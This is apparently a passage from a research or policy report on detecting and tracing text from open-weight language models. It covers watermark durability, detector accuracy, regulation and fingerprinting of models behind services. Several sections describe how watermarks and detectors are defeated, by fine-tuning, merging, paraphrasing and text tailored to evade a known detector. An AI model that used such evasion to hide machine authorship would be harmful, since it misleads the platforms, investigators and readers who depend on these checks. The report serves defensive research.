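People who download a model often change it, usually for innocent reasons. They *quantise* it, storing the weights less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. They *prune* it by setting less important weights to zero, fine-tune it for a particular task, or *merge* it with another model by averaging the two sets of weights. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face alone.

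A mark is *durable* if tests can still detect it after such changes. The term comes from Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, who tested five ways of marking Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, and judged none of them durable enough. Later methods have improved on some of these results. The table gives the share of marked texts that each test caught:

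| Study | Change to the marked model | Caught before | Caught after | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, distilled green list | 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 99% | 35% | 5% |
| | Equal merge with the unmarked original | 99% | 50% | 5% |
| Zhao and colleagues, MarkTune | 8-bit quantisation | 96% | 75% | 1% |
| | Equal merge with the unmarked original | 96% | 58% | 1% |
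| Xue and colleagues, OpenMark | 300 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 92% | 43% | 1% |
| | 1,500 steps of the same | 92% | 17% | 1% |
| | Equal merge with the unmarked original | 92% | 28% | 1% |
| Bakshi and colleagues, OpenStamp | Fine-tuning to follow instructions, tested on news text | about 100% | 100% | 1% |

The rows don't rank the methods, because the studies used different models and settings. Detection rates also depend on the false positive rate. Xue and colleagues report in their abstract that OpenMark still catches 57% of texts after an equal merge, but the test they used wrongly flags one unmarked text in 20. At a false positive rate of 1%, OpenMark catches 28%. Even 1% is far too high for screening a large platform, where it would mean 10,000 false alarms for every million human-written posts. At a false positive rate of one in 10,000, MarkTune's detection rate falls from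 96% to 80%, even with an unaltered model.

Quantisation and pruning usually do little harm. Gloaguen and colleagues still caught at least 98% of texts from the distilled green list after either change, and OpenStamp kept nearly all its signal after quantisation. MarkTune's drop to 75% is an exception, and OpenMark's detection rate fell to 77% under the same kind of quantisation. The stricter false positive rate may explain part of the difference, since OpenMark still caught 93% at a false positive rate of 5%.

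Fine-tuning does much more damage. Every watermark that Gloaguen and colleagues tested with full fine-tuning had faded badly after 500 steps on general web text, a modest amount of training. In Xue and colleagues' own comparison, OpenMark's watermark could still be detected in 17% of texts after 1,500 steps on mathematics, against 8% for earlier methods. MarkTune kept much of its signal after a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, but Zhao and colleagues did not try full fine-tuning, the most damaging common change, on the finished model.

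The mark also fades fastest in the kind of text that the model is fine-tuned to write. After Bakshi and colleagues trained their marked model to follow instructions, their test detected the mark in every news text but in only 70% of its answers to instructions. For a distilled green list, detection in the answers was 9%. Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned a marked model on German, and detection fell from 99% to 17% on German text, compared with 34% on English text. Someone who fine-tunes a model to write scam messages would therefore probably weaken the mark most in those messages.

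Scharff and colleagues concentrate on merging. At each step of training, their method makes a temporary merge of the marked model with the unmarked original, and trains the marked model so that even the merged copy carries the mark. They then fine-tuned the result separately on German and on mathematics and merged the two versions equally:

| Text tested | Ordinary distilled green list | Trained against merging |
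|---|---|---|
| English | 35% | 47% |
| German | 22% | 70% |
| Mathematics | 8% | 53% |

All these figures are at a false positive rate of 1%. The German result is surprising because it is well above the rate for either of the two models that went into the merge (17% and 40%). Merging restored part of the watermark that fine-tuning had removed, perhaps because averaging the models diluted the changes from each round of fine-tuning. But the method gave almost no protection against fine-tuning itself. On English text, the German version did no better than one with an ordinary distilled watermark.

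More training on marked text may help the watermark survive later fine-tuning. In a small trial with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Gloaguen and colleagues embedded the mark using about 9 billion tokens of training instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the test detected the mark in 63% of texts, compared with 47% for the usual amount of training, at a false positive rate of 1%. This approach would be expensive for a large model, and nobody knows whether it would work as well.

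People can also change the text after the model writes it. Zhao and colleagues ran watermarked texts through an automatic paraphraser. Detection fell from 96% to 14% for the moderate green list and from 99% to 58% for SynthID, but only from 96% to 85% for MarkTune. Under heavier paraphrasing, no method in their comparison caught more than about a quarter of the texts.

All of these methods work less well on short texts. MarkTune's test detected the watermark in 96% of 200-token texts but only 41% of 50-token texts, about the length of a short email. Investigators could partly overcome this by pooling messages that other evidence, such as a shared sender or link, already ties to one campaign. By the green-list formula, fifteen 50-token messages with 57.5% green tokens would together pass the threshold of 4, although each alone would score only about 1. The messages would have to differ from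 one another, since repeated phrases add no independent evidence. A badly weakened watermark might therefore help identify the model behind a campaign even if it is too weak to detect in a single message.

There is less evidence for agents. Xue and colleagues watermarked a model that worked as a simple agent, and their test caught 82% of its final answers at a false positive rate of 1%. The agent's accuracy on its tasks fell by 8.4%. The test covered only the final answers, not the commands the agent issued or the pages it visited, and an agent breaking into a server may never write a final answer that anyone outside sees.

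### The impossibility theorem

These failures may reflect more than a young field. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, proves that strong watermarks, which no attacker can remove without making the output noticeably worse, are impossible under certain assumptions. The result covers images as well as text, and it holds even if the key is secret.

The theorem rests on two main assumptions about the attacker. The first is that the attacker can tell whether an altered text still answers the prompt as well as before. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often. A chain of these changes must also be able to lead from any good answer to any other, without going round in a fixed cycle. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), a later study of the same theorem, sets out these conditions formally.

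If they hold, and the watermark has a low false positive rate, an attacker who doesn't know the key can end up with a good text that the detector no longer flags. A detector with few false positives must leave most good answers unflagged, so an attacker who can move freely among good answers will almost certainly reach an unflagged one. A more sophisticated watermark doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on how the watermark works.

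How much this matters depends on whether real attackers meet the conditions. *Sandcastles in the Storm* found that they often don't. Altered texts kept traces of their origin after hundreds of edits, and the best automatic judges of quality were right only 77% of the time. Automated attacks removed the watermark in 26% of cases, or only 10% after human reviewers rejected the texts that had become worse. Language models have since become much better at editing and judging text, so an attacker today would probably succeed more often.

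The theorem still allows weaker watermarks that catch people who don't try to remove them. Many spammers and students won't try, and those who do will spend time and money. The theorem also doesn't make a positive result less reliable, since it concerns the removal of watermarks rather than false positives. But it does rule out relying on a watermark against a capable opponent who has a reason to remove it. With open weights, such an opponent can alter the model as well as the text.

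### Forged marks and detection keys

Someone may also want to put a company's watermark where it doesn't belong, such as on a racist leaflet, and the company may get the blame. With a hosted model, the forger has to learn enough about the green lists to imitate them or persuade the model to write the leaflet. With an open-weight model, the forger can run the model, stripping its safeguards first if necessary, and the output will carry a genuine watermark.

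Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that forgery is not a fundamental problem for open-weight marks. Everyone knows that strangers can run the model, so readers can infer little about the developer from a mark on its output. This is fair with regard to the developer's reputation, but forgery could still harm other people. A malicious person could have a marked model reword a journalist's genuine article, publish the result under the journalist's name, and then cite the mark as evidence that the article was machine-written. A positive test shows that the words probably came from a marked model, but not who ran it or why. For the same reason, nobody should treat the mark as a sign that a deployment is approved.

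A mark also doesn't always identify the exact model. In Xue and colleagues' tests on three models with separate marks, each detector flagged 91 to 92% of the texts from its own model and at most 1.3% of those from the others, which is good enough to tell marked models apart. But marks can pass from one model to another. When Zhao and colleagues trained an unmarked copy of Llama 2 to imitate a marked one, the test flagged 92% of the copy's texts, compared with 98% of the marked model's. An investigator should therefore read a positive result as pointing to a family of related models.

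The developer also has to decide who can run the test. With a public key, anyone can check a text, but a forger can use the same key to write text that passes, and an evader can use it to confirm that altered text no longer passes. With a secret key, outsiders have to send texts to the key holder and trust the answers. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that the key holder still has to watch for users who submit many slight variations of one text to learn the watermark's token lists.

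Choosing how many previous tokens determine each green list involves a similar compromise. With only one, a patient observer can work out many of the lists from the model's output. Using several makes the lists much harder to learn, but changing one word then disturbs the test at several later positions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest using two or three previous tokens for the basic method. They also suggest switching among several keys, but then the detector has to try each one and raise its threshold to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm.

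OpenStamp and OpenMark both need secret detectors, so outsiders depend on the developer to test for the mark. If the developer closes down or loses interest, nobody can test for it any more, even though the model will remain in use. A public authority could hold copies of the keys, but that raises the question of who should control them.

### Developers who add no mark

Even a perfectly durable watermark doesn't help with a model whose developer never added one. Someone planning to misuse a model probably has many unmarked models to choose from, because Casper and colleagues found no reported tracing technique for any of the ten model families they checked, and many older models predate such methods.

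The share of machine-written text that a test can catch is roughly the share that comes from marked models multiplied by the detection rate after users have altered those models. To take invented numbers, if half of the text from open-weight models came from marked ones and the test caught 40% of that half, it would catch 20% overall. Misusers would probably be better than average at avoiding marked models. As with missing credentials, the absence of a mark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text, since it may also come from an unmarked model or a marked model that someone has fine-tuned.

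Laws could raise the first of these shares by requiring developers to add marks. The European Union, California and China all have rules on marking AI output, but they apply unevenly to open-weight releases.

The EU's rule is the broadest. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as this is technically feasible. The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other duties but not from this one. But the duty applies to AI systems, and weights alone are arguably only a component of a system. To close this gap, the first draft of the accompanying code of practice, from December 2025, called for developers of open-weight models to build a mark into the weights during training. The code is voluntary, though, and given the durability results, it is doubtful that any current method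 would meet the Act's requirement for robust and reliable marks once users start fine-tuning.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users, and covers images, video and audio but not text. A provider that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep the system's ability to add hidden disclosures, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed it. But revoking a licence doesn't delete a downloaded copy. An amendment passed in 2025 may matter more here, because it puts part of the duty on platforms such as Hugging Face, which are much easier to find than the people who upload altered models. From January 2027, websites that offer model weights or source code for download must not knowingly make available a generative system that lacks the required disclosures.

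China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require online services to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. They encourage watermarks without generally requiring them, and they forbid maliciously removing or forging labels. The duties fall mainly on companies that offer services to the public. A company that runs an open-weight model as a public chatbot has to label its output, but it is unclear whether a developer that only publishes the weights has to build anything into them. Metadata is also a poor substitute for a watermark in text, because copying the words into an email removes it.

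Authorities would also have to check that developers had complied, which is difficult without the key. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) examines a test that tries to find a green-list mark from the outside. The auditor repeatedly asks a model to choose a word after sentences the auditor controls, and checks whether the choices shift with the preceding words as they would under a green list. But a model without a watermark may also prefer one word after a certain phrase, and the test can't distinguish some of these preferences from a watermark. A regulator would therefore do better to require a working detector from developers and try it on texts generated from the released weights.

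## Recognising machine-written text that carries no watermark

If a text never had a watermark, or fine-tuning has removed it, a detector must rely on the wording alone. The best detectors now catch nearly all the ordinary output of well-known models and rarely flag human writing. They do far worse on text from a privately fine-tuned model, and anyone who misuses an open-weight model can easily fine-tune it.

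Most detectors either measure how predictable a text is to a language model or use a classifier trained on examples of human and machine writing.

### Measuring predictability

A language model mostly picks tokens that it gives a high probability, so its text tends to be easy for another language model to predict. People choose unlikely words more often. A predictability test feeds the text to a *reference model* and records the probability it gave each token based on the preceding ones. Averaging these probabilities on a logarithmic scale and inverting the result gives the text's *perplexity*. If a typical token had a one-in-eight chance, the perplexity is 8. The tester flags texts whose perplexity falls below a threshold.

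Suppose human restaurant reviews usually have a perplexity above 15 and machine-written ones below 10. A threshold of 12 would separate them well, but it might flag most legal notices, which are predictable whoever writes them. The tester therefore needs samples of the kind of writing being tested to set the threshold, even though the method needs no training.

Later methods try to reduce this problem. DetectGPT makes many small changes to a text and measures how they affect its probability under a language model. Changes to machine-written text usually make it less probable, because the model picked likely wording in the first place, while changes to human text have more mixed effects. Binoculars uses two open-weight models and compares how unlikely the text is according to one model with how unlikely the other model's predictions are according to the first.

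Most of these tests work best when the reference model is the one that wrote the text. Outsiders can't use a closed model this way, so they have to substitute another. They can use an open-weight model directly, so open weights help the defender. This advantage shrinks once an operator fine-tunes the model and keeps the new version private.

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, measured how much it shrinks. They fine-tuned four models on ordinary tweets and had them write tweets about 11 contested topics, such as Brexit and abortion. They scored some of the detectors by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human-written one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

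A faster version of DetectGPT detected text from one small fine-tuned Llama model with an AUROC of 0.815 when it used that same model as its reference. The AUROC fell to 0.720 with the original Llama as the reference, and to 0.690 with another model that the researchers had made from the same Llama using more of the same tweets. A defender who correctly guessed the base model and copied the fine-tuning would therefore still detect the text much less reliably than one who had the model itself.

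### Training a classifier

*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) describes how developers usually build a classifier. They collect text from before 2022, when people wrote almost everything, and have language models rewrite each piece so that both versions cover the same content. They then train a smaller model to tell the human and machine versions apart. The developer of Pangram, a leading commercial detector, trained it on millions of texts in dozens of domains and keeps adding examples near the boundary between human and machine writing, which reduces false alarms.

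A classifier needs samples of a model's writing, or of very similar writing, but not the model's weights or probabilities, so it works equally well on closed and open models. Ren and colleagues found that accuracy can exceed 99% with such samples. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) reports that detectors trained on particular models or model families reached up to 99.6% accuracy, measured token by token, across 21 models.

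Without such samples, accuracy can fall sharply. When Dawkins and colleagues trained a classifier on the fine-tuned Llama's own tweets, it was right 86% of the time on an equal mix of human and machine tweets. Training on the sibling's tweets reduced this to 78%, and training on the original Llama's reduced it to 56%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Ren and colleagues saw a similar drop between two public open-weight models. A classifier trained on text from Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of text from gpt-oss-120b.

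An unfamiliar kind of writing can reduce a detector's accuracy as much as an unfamiliar model can. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained classifiers on ChatGPT's answers and tested them on text from five other models, all open-weight. On the dataset that had supplied the training examples, one classifier reached an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.993. On a different dataset, another classifier scored between 0.499 and 0.607, whichever model had written the answers. Because the classifiers differed, the gap exaggerates the effect of changing datasets. But *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) also found that strong classifiers can label human writing from unfamiliar domains as machine-written with high confidence. Predictability tests have the same problem. In *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) found both these tests and trained classifiers brittle when the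 model or style changed.

### Asking a frontier model

In 2026 it became possible to get similar results by asking a general-purpose model who wrote a text. This is the most literal use of approved AI systems to recognise the output of others. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave ten models the same instructions and one document at a time, with no web access or reference texts. The 36,427 documents came from 24 public datasets and included student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews.

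Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1 also caught 97% and flagged no human texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the company hardly benefits from a finding that general-purpose models match its product. Those models can also be cheaper. At standard prices, screening 1,000 documents cost $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram.

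More capable models seem to be better at this task. On a smaller sample that included AI-edited documents, GPT-4o judged who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy in 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached 83%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also open-weight, wrongly flagged 14% of the fully human texts. A platform that wants the most accurate detection by this method therefore has to buy it from one of a few leading companies.

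The method also creates a privacy risk. Fable 5.2 could name the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. If a forum uses such a model to check whether anonymous posts are machine-written, the model may also be able to identify the people who wrote them.

### The theoretical limit

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argued that detection would become harder as models improved. They found that automatic paraphrasing cut the AUROC of predictability tests from 0.965 to 0.252, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Better detectors might fix that weakness, so they also calculated a limit on how well any detector could perform.

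The limit depends on the *total variation distance*, or TV, between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the chance that a human text is in the set and the chance that a machine text is. It is 0 if people and machines produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

A detector in effect picks out a set of texts, namely those it flags, so the gap between its true and false positive rates can't exceed TV:

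true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

The true positive rate also can't exceed 1. Drawing the highest permitted curve and calculating the area under it gives Sadasivan and colleagues' bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Calculation | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 | 0.875 | 51% |
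| 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column matters more for policing, because a detector with an AUROC of 0.875 might still miss half of all machine text if its users hold the false positive rate to 1%.

The formula is sound, so the disagreement is about how large TV is and whether it is shrinking. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that better models would imitate people more closely. They supported this by comparing the output of GPT-2 models of different sizes with human web text, and the larger models came closer. But they sorted the tokens into five groups to make the calculation manageable, and compared only the sequences of groups. This discards most of the differences between the texts and can only make them look more alike.

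Later detection results suggest that TV is still large for ordinary machine text. On an equal mix of human and machine texts, no detector can be right more than (1 + TV)/2 of the time, so 99% accuracy, which Ren and colleagues describe, requires a TV of at least 0.98 for the kinds of text tested. Models have improved greatly since GPT-2, but their writing can still be distinguished from people's, perhaps because developers train them to be helpful assistants rather than to write like a random person on the internet.

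Fine-tuning probably reduces the distance. The best classifier that Dawkins and colleagues tried was right 99.9% of the time on GPT-4o's tweets but only 71.6% after they fine-tuned GPT-4o, even though they trained the classifier on the fine-tuned model's tweets. That accuracy shows only that TV is at least 0.43. A better classifier might be more accurate, but the limit could already matter for short texts from fine-tuned models.

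### One text or many

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that investigators often have more than one text. If several texts come from the same source, the relevant distance is between whole collections of texts, and it approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. Enough samples will therefore separate human and machine writing unless the two are exactly the same.

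According to their theorem, the number of independent samples needed grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC))

where AUROC is the score the investigator wants to reach. Halving TV quadruples the number of samples. Raising the target from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles it.

Suppose a weak detector flags 60% of a bot's posts and 40% of a person's. It is nearly useless on a single post. Over 100 independent posts from each, it would flag about 60 of the bot's and 40 of the person's. A rule that classifies any account with at least 55 flagged posts as a bot would catch about 87% of bots and misclassify about 0.2% of people.

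In an experiment on news and encyclopedia passages, Chakraborty and colleagues found that giving a simple classifier two samples instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. The machine text came from older models that were easier to recognise, so the size of the gain may differ for current ones. Longer texts also help, as they do with watermarks, because they too give the classifier more evidence.

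But real samples are rarely independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to related samples and found that investigators then need more of them. Related errors can also lead to false accusations. In the example above, a person whose style triggered the detector on 60% of posts would look exactly like a bot, and collecting more posts would only make the false accusation look more certain.

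An investigator may have many samples from a social media account's history, a chatbot that will answer repeated questions, or messages that other evidence ties to one campaign. Often there is only one sample, such as a student's essay, a job application, a threatening letter or a review from a new account. If an account mixes human and machine posts, its average score may fall between those typical of human and machine text and be inconclusive.

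### What audits have found

Many earlier studies used RAID, a benchmark that Dugan and colleagues published in 2024. Studies from that period found detectors brittle, but Ren and colleagues say that modern classifiers generally get near-perfect scores on such benchmarks. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, made no errors on 200 human texts from RAID. Because RAID's machine text came from older models, the study also tested the detectors on 200 new texts generated with GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and both detected all of them. RAID is now more useful for studying the weaknesses of older detectors than for testing current products.

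In a larger audit, Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news, novels, blogs, reviews and résumés. Four closed models each wrote a counterpart to every passage. A later audit by Epoch AI, a research organisation, used 495 passages by 99 writers and the detector versions available in June 2026. Three closed models wrote texts from short, plain prompts and also wrote texts in the style of each author. The ranges for Jabarian and Imas cover different genres and models:

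| Audit and type of machine text | Detector | Machine texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, counterparts to human passages | Pangram | 98–100% | 0–0.8% |
| | GPTZero | 93–100% | 0–2.4% |
| | Originality.ai | 96–100% | 0–2.2% |
| | Open-source RoBERTa | 49–99% | 31–78% |
| Epoch AI, plain prompts | Pangram | 100% | 0% |
| | GPTZero | 99% | 0% |
| | Originality.ai | nearly 100% | 4% |
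| Epoch AI, imitating an author | Pangram | 90% | 0% |
| | GPTZero | 89% | 0% |
| | Originality.ai | 82% | 4% |

The commercial detectors did well in both audits, while the free one, which its developers had trained on GPT-2's output, was unusable. But Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold using the same texts they used to measure its errors, which makes the results look better than they should. With a single fixed threshold for all genres, Pangram still did very well, but Originality.ai missed up to 37% of the texts from one model. Epoch AI found no false alarms in 495 passages, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Neither audit included an open-weight model.

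Short texts were harder for some detectors. On product reviews under 50 words, GPTZero missed between 1% and 13%, depending on the model, while Pangram missed at most 1.5%. In Epoch AI's imitation test, scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and each detector missed about a quarter or more of the texts.

False alarms may also be more common outside such tests. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran an open version of Pangram on web pages from before machine-written text was common, so nearly every page it flagged was a false alarm. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human text on benchmarks, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The commercial product may do better. *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of mathematical writing, quotes a false positive rate of 0.004% from the maker's technical report on Pangram 4. To confirm a rate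 that low, an outsider would need to test about 75,000 human texts without a false alarm.

Organisations can check for this problem by running the detector on their own older documents. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran this check on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release, and Pangram and GPTZero rarely labelled them as AI-written. But when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted less confident ones, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold. In 2026, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS ran Pangram on pre-ChatGPT papers from another conference, after the detector had flagged a surprisingly large number of NeurIPS position papers.

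"Mixed" verdicts matter because many people write their own text and have a model polish it. In Desai and colleagues' smaller sample, the six best closed models recognised 77% to 81% of texts in which a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or edited the prose, while a trained detector called ProseLens recognised 48%. Part of the difficulty is defining AI prose. Desai and colleagues count any text that has passed through a model, even though the lightest edits in one dataset changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only if the editing passes a certain level. An investigator looking for fake reviews may not care about corrected grammar, so whoever uses a detector has to decide how much machine involvement should count.

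### The retraining cycle

A detector's accuracy depends partly on when someone measures it. When a new model comes out, detectors may fail to recognise its writing. Detector developers then collect samples and retrain their detectors, and accuracy recovers until the next model appears.

Ren and colleagues observed one turn of this cycle after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. When they had the model rewrite scientific abstracts, Pangram labelled only 34% of the results as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it detected older models' text almost perfectly. Its performance improved greatly after an update in May. Pangram's maker had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text at the time. Differences in the length or subject of the texts may explain the gap between the two figures, but an audit from February would still have been a poor guide to the detector's performance on those abstracts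 in March.

The developer of a detector can close this gap for a widely available model by generating as many samples from it as needed. They can't do this for a privately fine-tuned model, because they may never learn that it exists and can't obtain labelled samples.

Detectors perform poorly on fine-tuned models. When Dawkins and colleagues tested GPTZero on tweets from four original models and an equal number of human tweets, it classified between 82% and 97% correctly. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to 50% for all four models. Human readers did little better, with 54% accuracy on tweets from the fine-tuned GPT-4o. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on the detection of literary texts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), detectors flagged 97% of texts from prompted models but only 3% of those from versions of ChatGPT fine-tuned on a single author's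 works. Neither study's models were fine-tuned specifically to fool detectors, so an operator could cause the same problem just by fine-tuning a model for a more natural style.

Deliberate evasion also works, though results vary. In Jabarian and Imas's audit, a commercial rewriting tool made GPTZero miss about half or more of the texts in most genres but hardly affected Pangram. In a test by Ren and colleagues, Pangram caught 96% of ordinary abstracts from gpt-oss-120b but only 27% of those tailored to evade it, while wrongly flagging almost no human abstracts. A detector's success against one popular rewriting tool is therefore weak evidence that it can withstand an opponent who studies it specifically. Such an opponent also has the advantage of moving second, because a published detector stays the same until its developer retrains it.

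Ren and colleagues propose letting the detector learn from the texts it receives. Their method takes known human texts and an unlabelled batch, and trains a classifier to label as much of the batch as possible as machine-written while still recognising the known human texts as human. If many texts in the batch come from the same model, the classifier can detect them by their similarity. The method caught 93% of the tailored text. After three rounds in which the researchers changed the text to evade the latest detector, it caught 99%, while an ordinary classifier, also retrained after each round, caught 49%.

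The method needs many texts at once, so it suits a platform that receives thousands of posts. A teacher with one essay can't use it alone, but a detection company could apply it to all the essays its customers submit. The method also depends on machine-written texts resembling one another, so it would have fewer similar texts to learn from if every operator fine-tuned a different model.

Human writing also changes over time, which makes false alarms more likely. Ren and colleagues trained classifiers on abstracts from 2010 and tested them on later ones, all from before modern language models. The classifiers wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from 2010 and 27% of those from 2020. People may now also be picking up habits from the machine-written text they read.

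Retraining doesn't easily fix this, because developers can no longer assume that people wrote recent text. Desai and colleagues had the same problem with news published after the models they tested. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of the articles that Pangram classified as human-written, and nobody could say for certain which detector was wrong. Ren and colleagues know of no solution except paying people to write under conditions that rule out AI help. A commercial detection company may be able to afford that, but academic researchers who want to check its claims will find it much harder.

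## Testing which model answers behind a service

A text detector can only analyze what a suspect has already written. If the suspect is a chatbot or a programming interface, an investigator can also use *active fingerprinting*, which means asking it questions and comparing the answers with those of known models.

Asking for the model's name doesn't work. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models ten times each, and only 20 of the 250 answers named the exact model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answer was gpt-4o-mini every time. An operator can also give the model a false name in its *system prompt*, the hidden instructions that come before a user's message.

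### How active fingerprinting works

The first method of this kind came from Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*. They built it for testing the security of applications, since an attacker who knows which model an application uses can prepare an attack tailored to it. An investigator can use the same procedure:

1. Choose the questions. A good question gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under different settings.
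2. Put the questions to known models and store the answers as references.
3. Put the same questions to the suspect service, repeating them if the method compares how often each answer occurs.
4. Measure how close the suspect's answers are to each reference.
5. Name the closest model, or decide that none is close enough.

False answers can also help identify a model. Few models can correctly state the size of their training data, but each tends to give a different wrong figure. LLMmap used eight questions and a trained classifier to pick the right model out of 42 more than 95% of the time.

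The service's settings complicate the comparison. One setting, *temperature*, controls how random a model's word choices are. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *DistDNA* that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's fingerprint about as much as switching to another model from the same family. They therefore stored references at several settings and collected four answers to each of 20 prompts. This method identified the right model out of 115 in 81% of cases, or 90% with a trained classifier.

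### A fingerprint from one-word answers

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used requests as simple as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

Bruckner sent ten such requests, each in four languages, to 165 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to the many companies hosting models. Most models answered each of the resulting 40 prompts 30 times, and the survey cost $34.44.

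To compare two models, Bruckner used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how much two sets of answer frequencies differ:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2

*P* and *Q* are the two models' answer frequencies, and *M* is their average. *H* is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. It is the sum of each answer's frequency times the base-2 logarithm of that frequency, with the sign reversed. The divergence is 0 if both models give each answer with the same frequency, and 1 if they have no answers in common.

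If one model calls "heads" in 90% of imaginary coin flips and another in 50%, the average is 70%. The entropies are 0.469 for the first model, 1 for the second and 0.881 for the average. Subtracting the mean of the two models' entropies from the entropy of the average gives a divergence of about 0.147. Bruckner averaged the divergence over all 40 combinations. Two halves of the same model's answers were typically 0.14 apart, because small samples differ by chance, while two different models were typically 0.46 apart.

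To check whether a service runs the model it advertises, an investigator sets a threshold for the distance. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects honest services as often as it accepts impostors. This rate was 7.3% with all 40 combinations, so an investigator would wrongly flag about 73 of every 1,000 honest services. With eight combinations, or roughly 120 one-word answers, it was 10.6%.

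These figures are somewhat optimistic because both halves of a model's answers came from the same mix of hosting companies. When Bruckner compared copies of a model run by different companies, the AUROC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Investigators will often face this harder case, since a suspect service rarely uses the same hardware and software as the reference.

Bruckner also tested whether the method could identify the family of a model that had no reference of its own. The nearest other model belonged to the same family in 59.5% of cases, compared with 18.4% by chance. The family was correct for 90% of the GPT models but only 58% of the Claude and Llama models.

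The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but Palmyra X5's answers were only 0.141 from those of an open-weight Qwen3 model, about the distance between two halves of one model's answers. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) later used different questions and found that the two models were each other's nearest neighbours. Writer has not named a base model for Palmyra X5, although it says that the successor, Palmyra x6, is based on GLM-5.2. The similarity is a good reason to ask Writer about Palmyra X5's origin, but it doesn't prove that the model came from Qwen.

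### Other questions and other kinds of access

Parikh asked for one-word answers to 96 everyday questions, such as "Name a smell". The method estimates how likely each known model was to give the suspect service's answers and picks the model with the highest overall likelihood. Rare answers count heavily. Suppose one model said "petrichor" in six of eight reference answers and another never did, and that the models gave ten different answers between them. With Parikh's small allowance for unseen answers, a single "petrichor" from the suspect service makes the first model 61 times more likely relative to the second.

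Forty answers were enough to identify the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. In a similar comparison on the same data, the Jensen–Shannon method was only 65% accurate, because one answer per question is too few to estimate frequencies well. Adding a system prompt reduced the accuracy of Parikh's method by 6 to 16 percentage points.

A medical or shopping chatbot may refuse an off-topic request, such as one to name a smell. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) therefore uses questions on the service's own subject. Each candidate model answers the same questions, continues the service's replies from partway through, and responds to a follow-up. The method then picks the candidate whose text is most similar to the service's. It sends the service two messages per starting question, and with three starting questions it was 80.6% accurate across 18 system prompts. A filter for off-topic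 messages would have blocked 3 of AdaptPrint's 54 questions, compared with 133 of 144 attempts to use LLMmap's questions.

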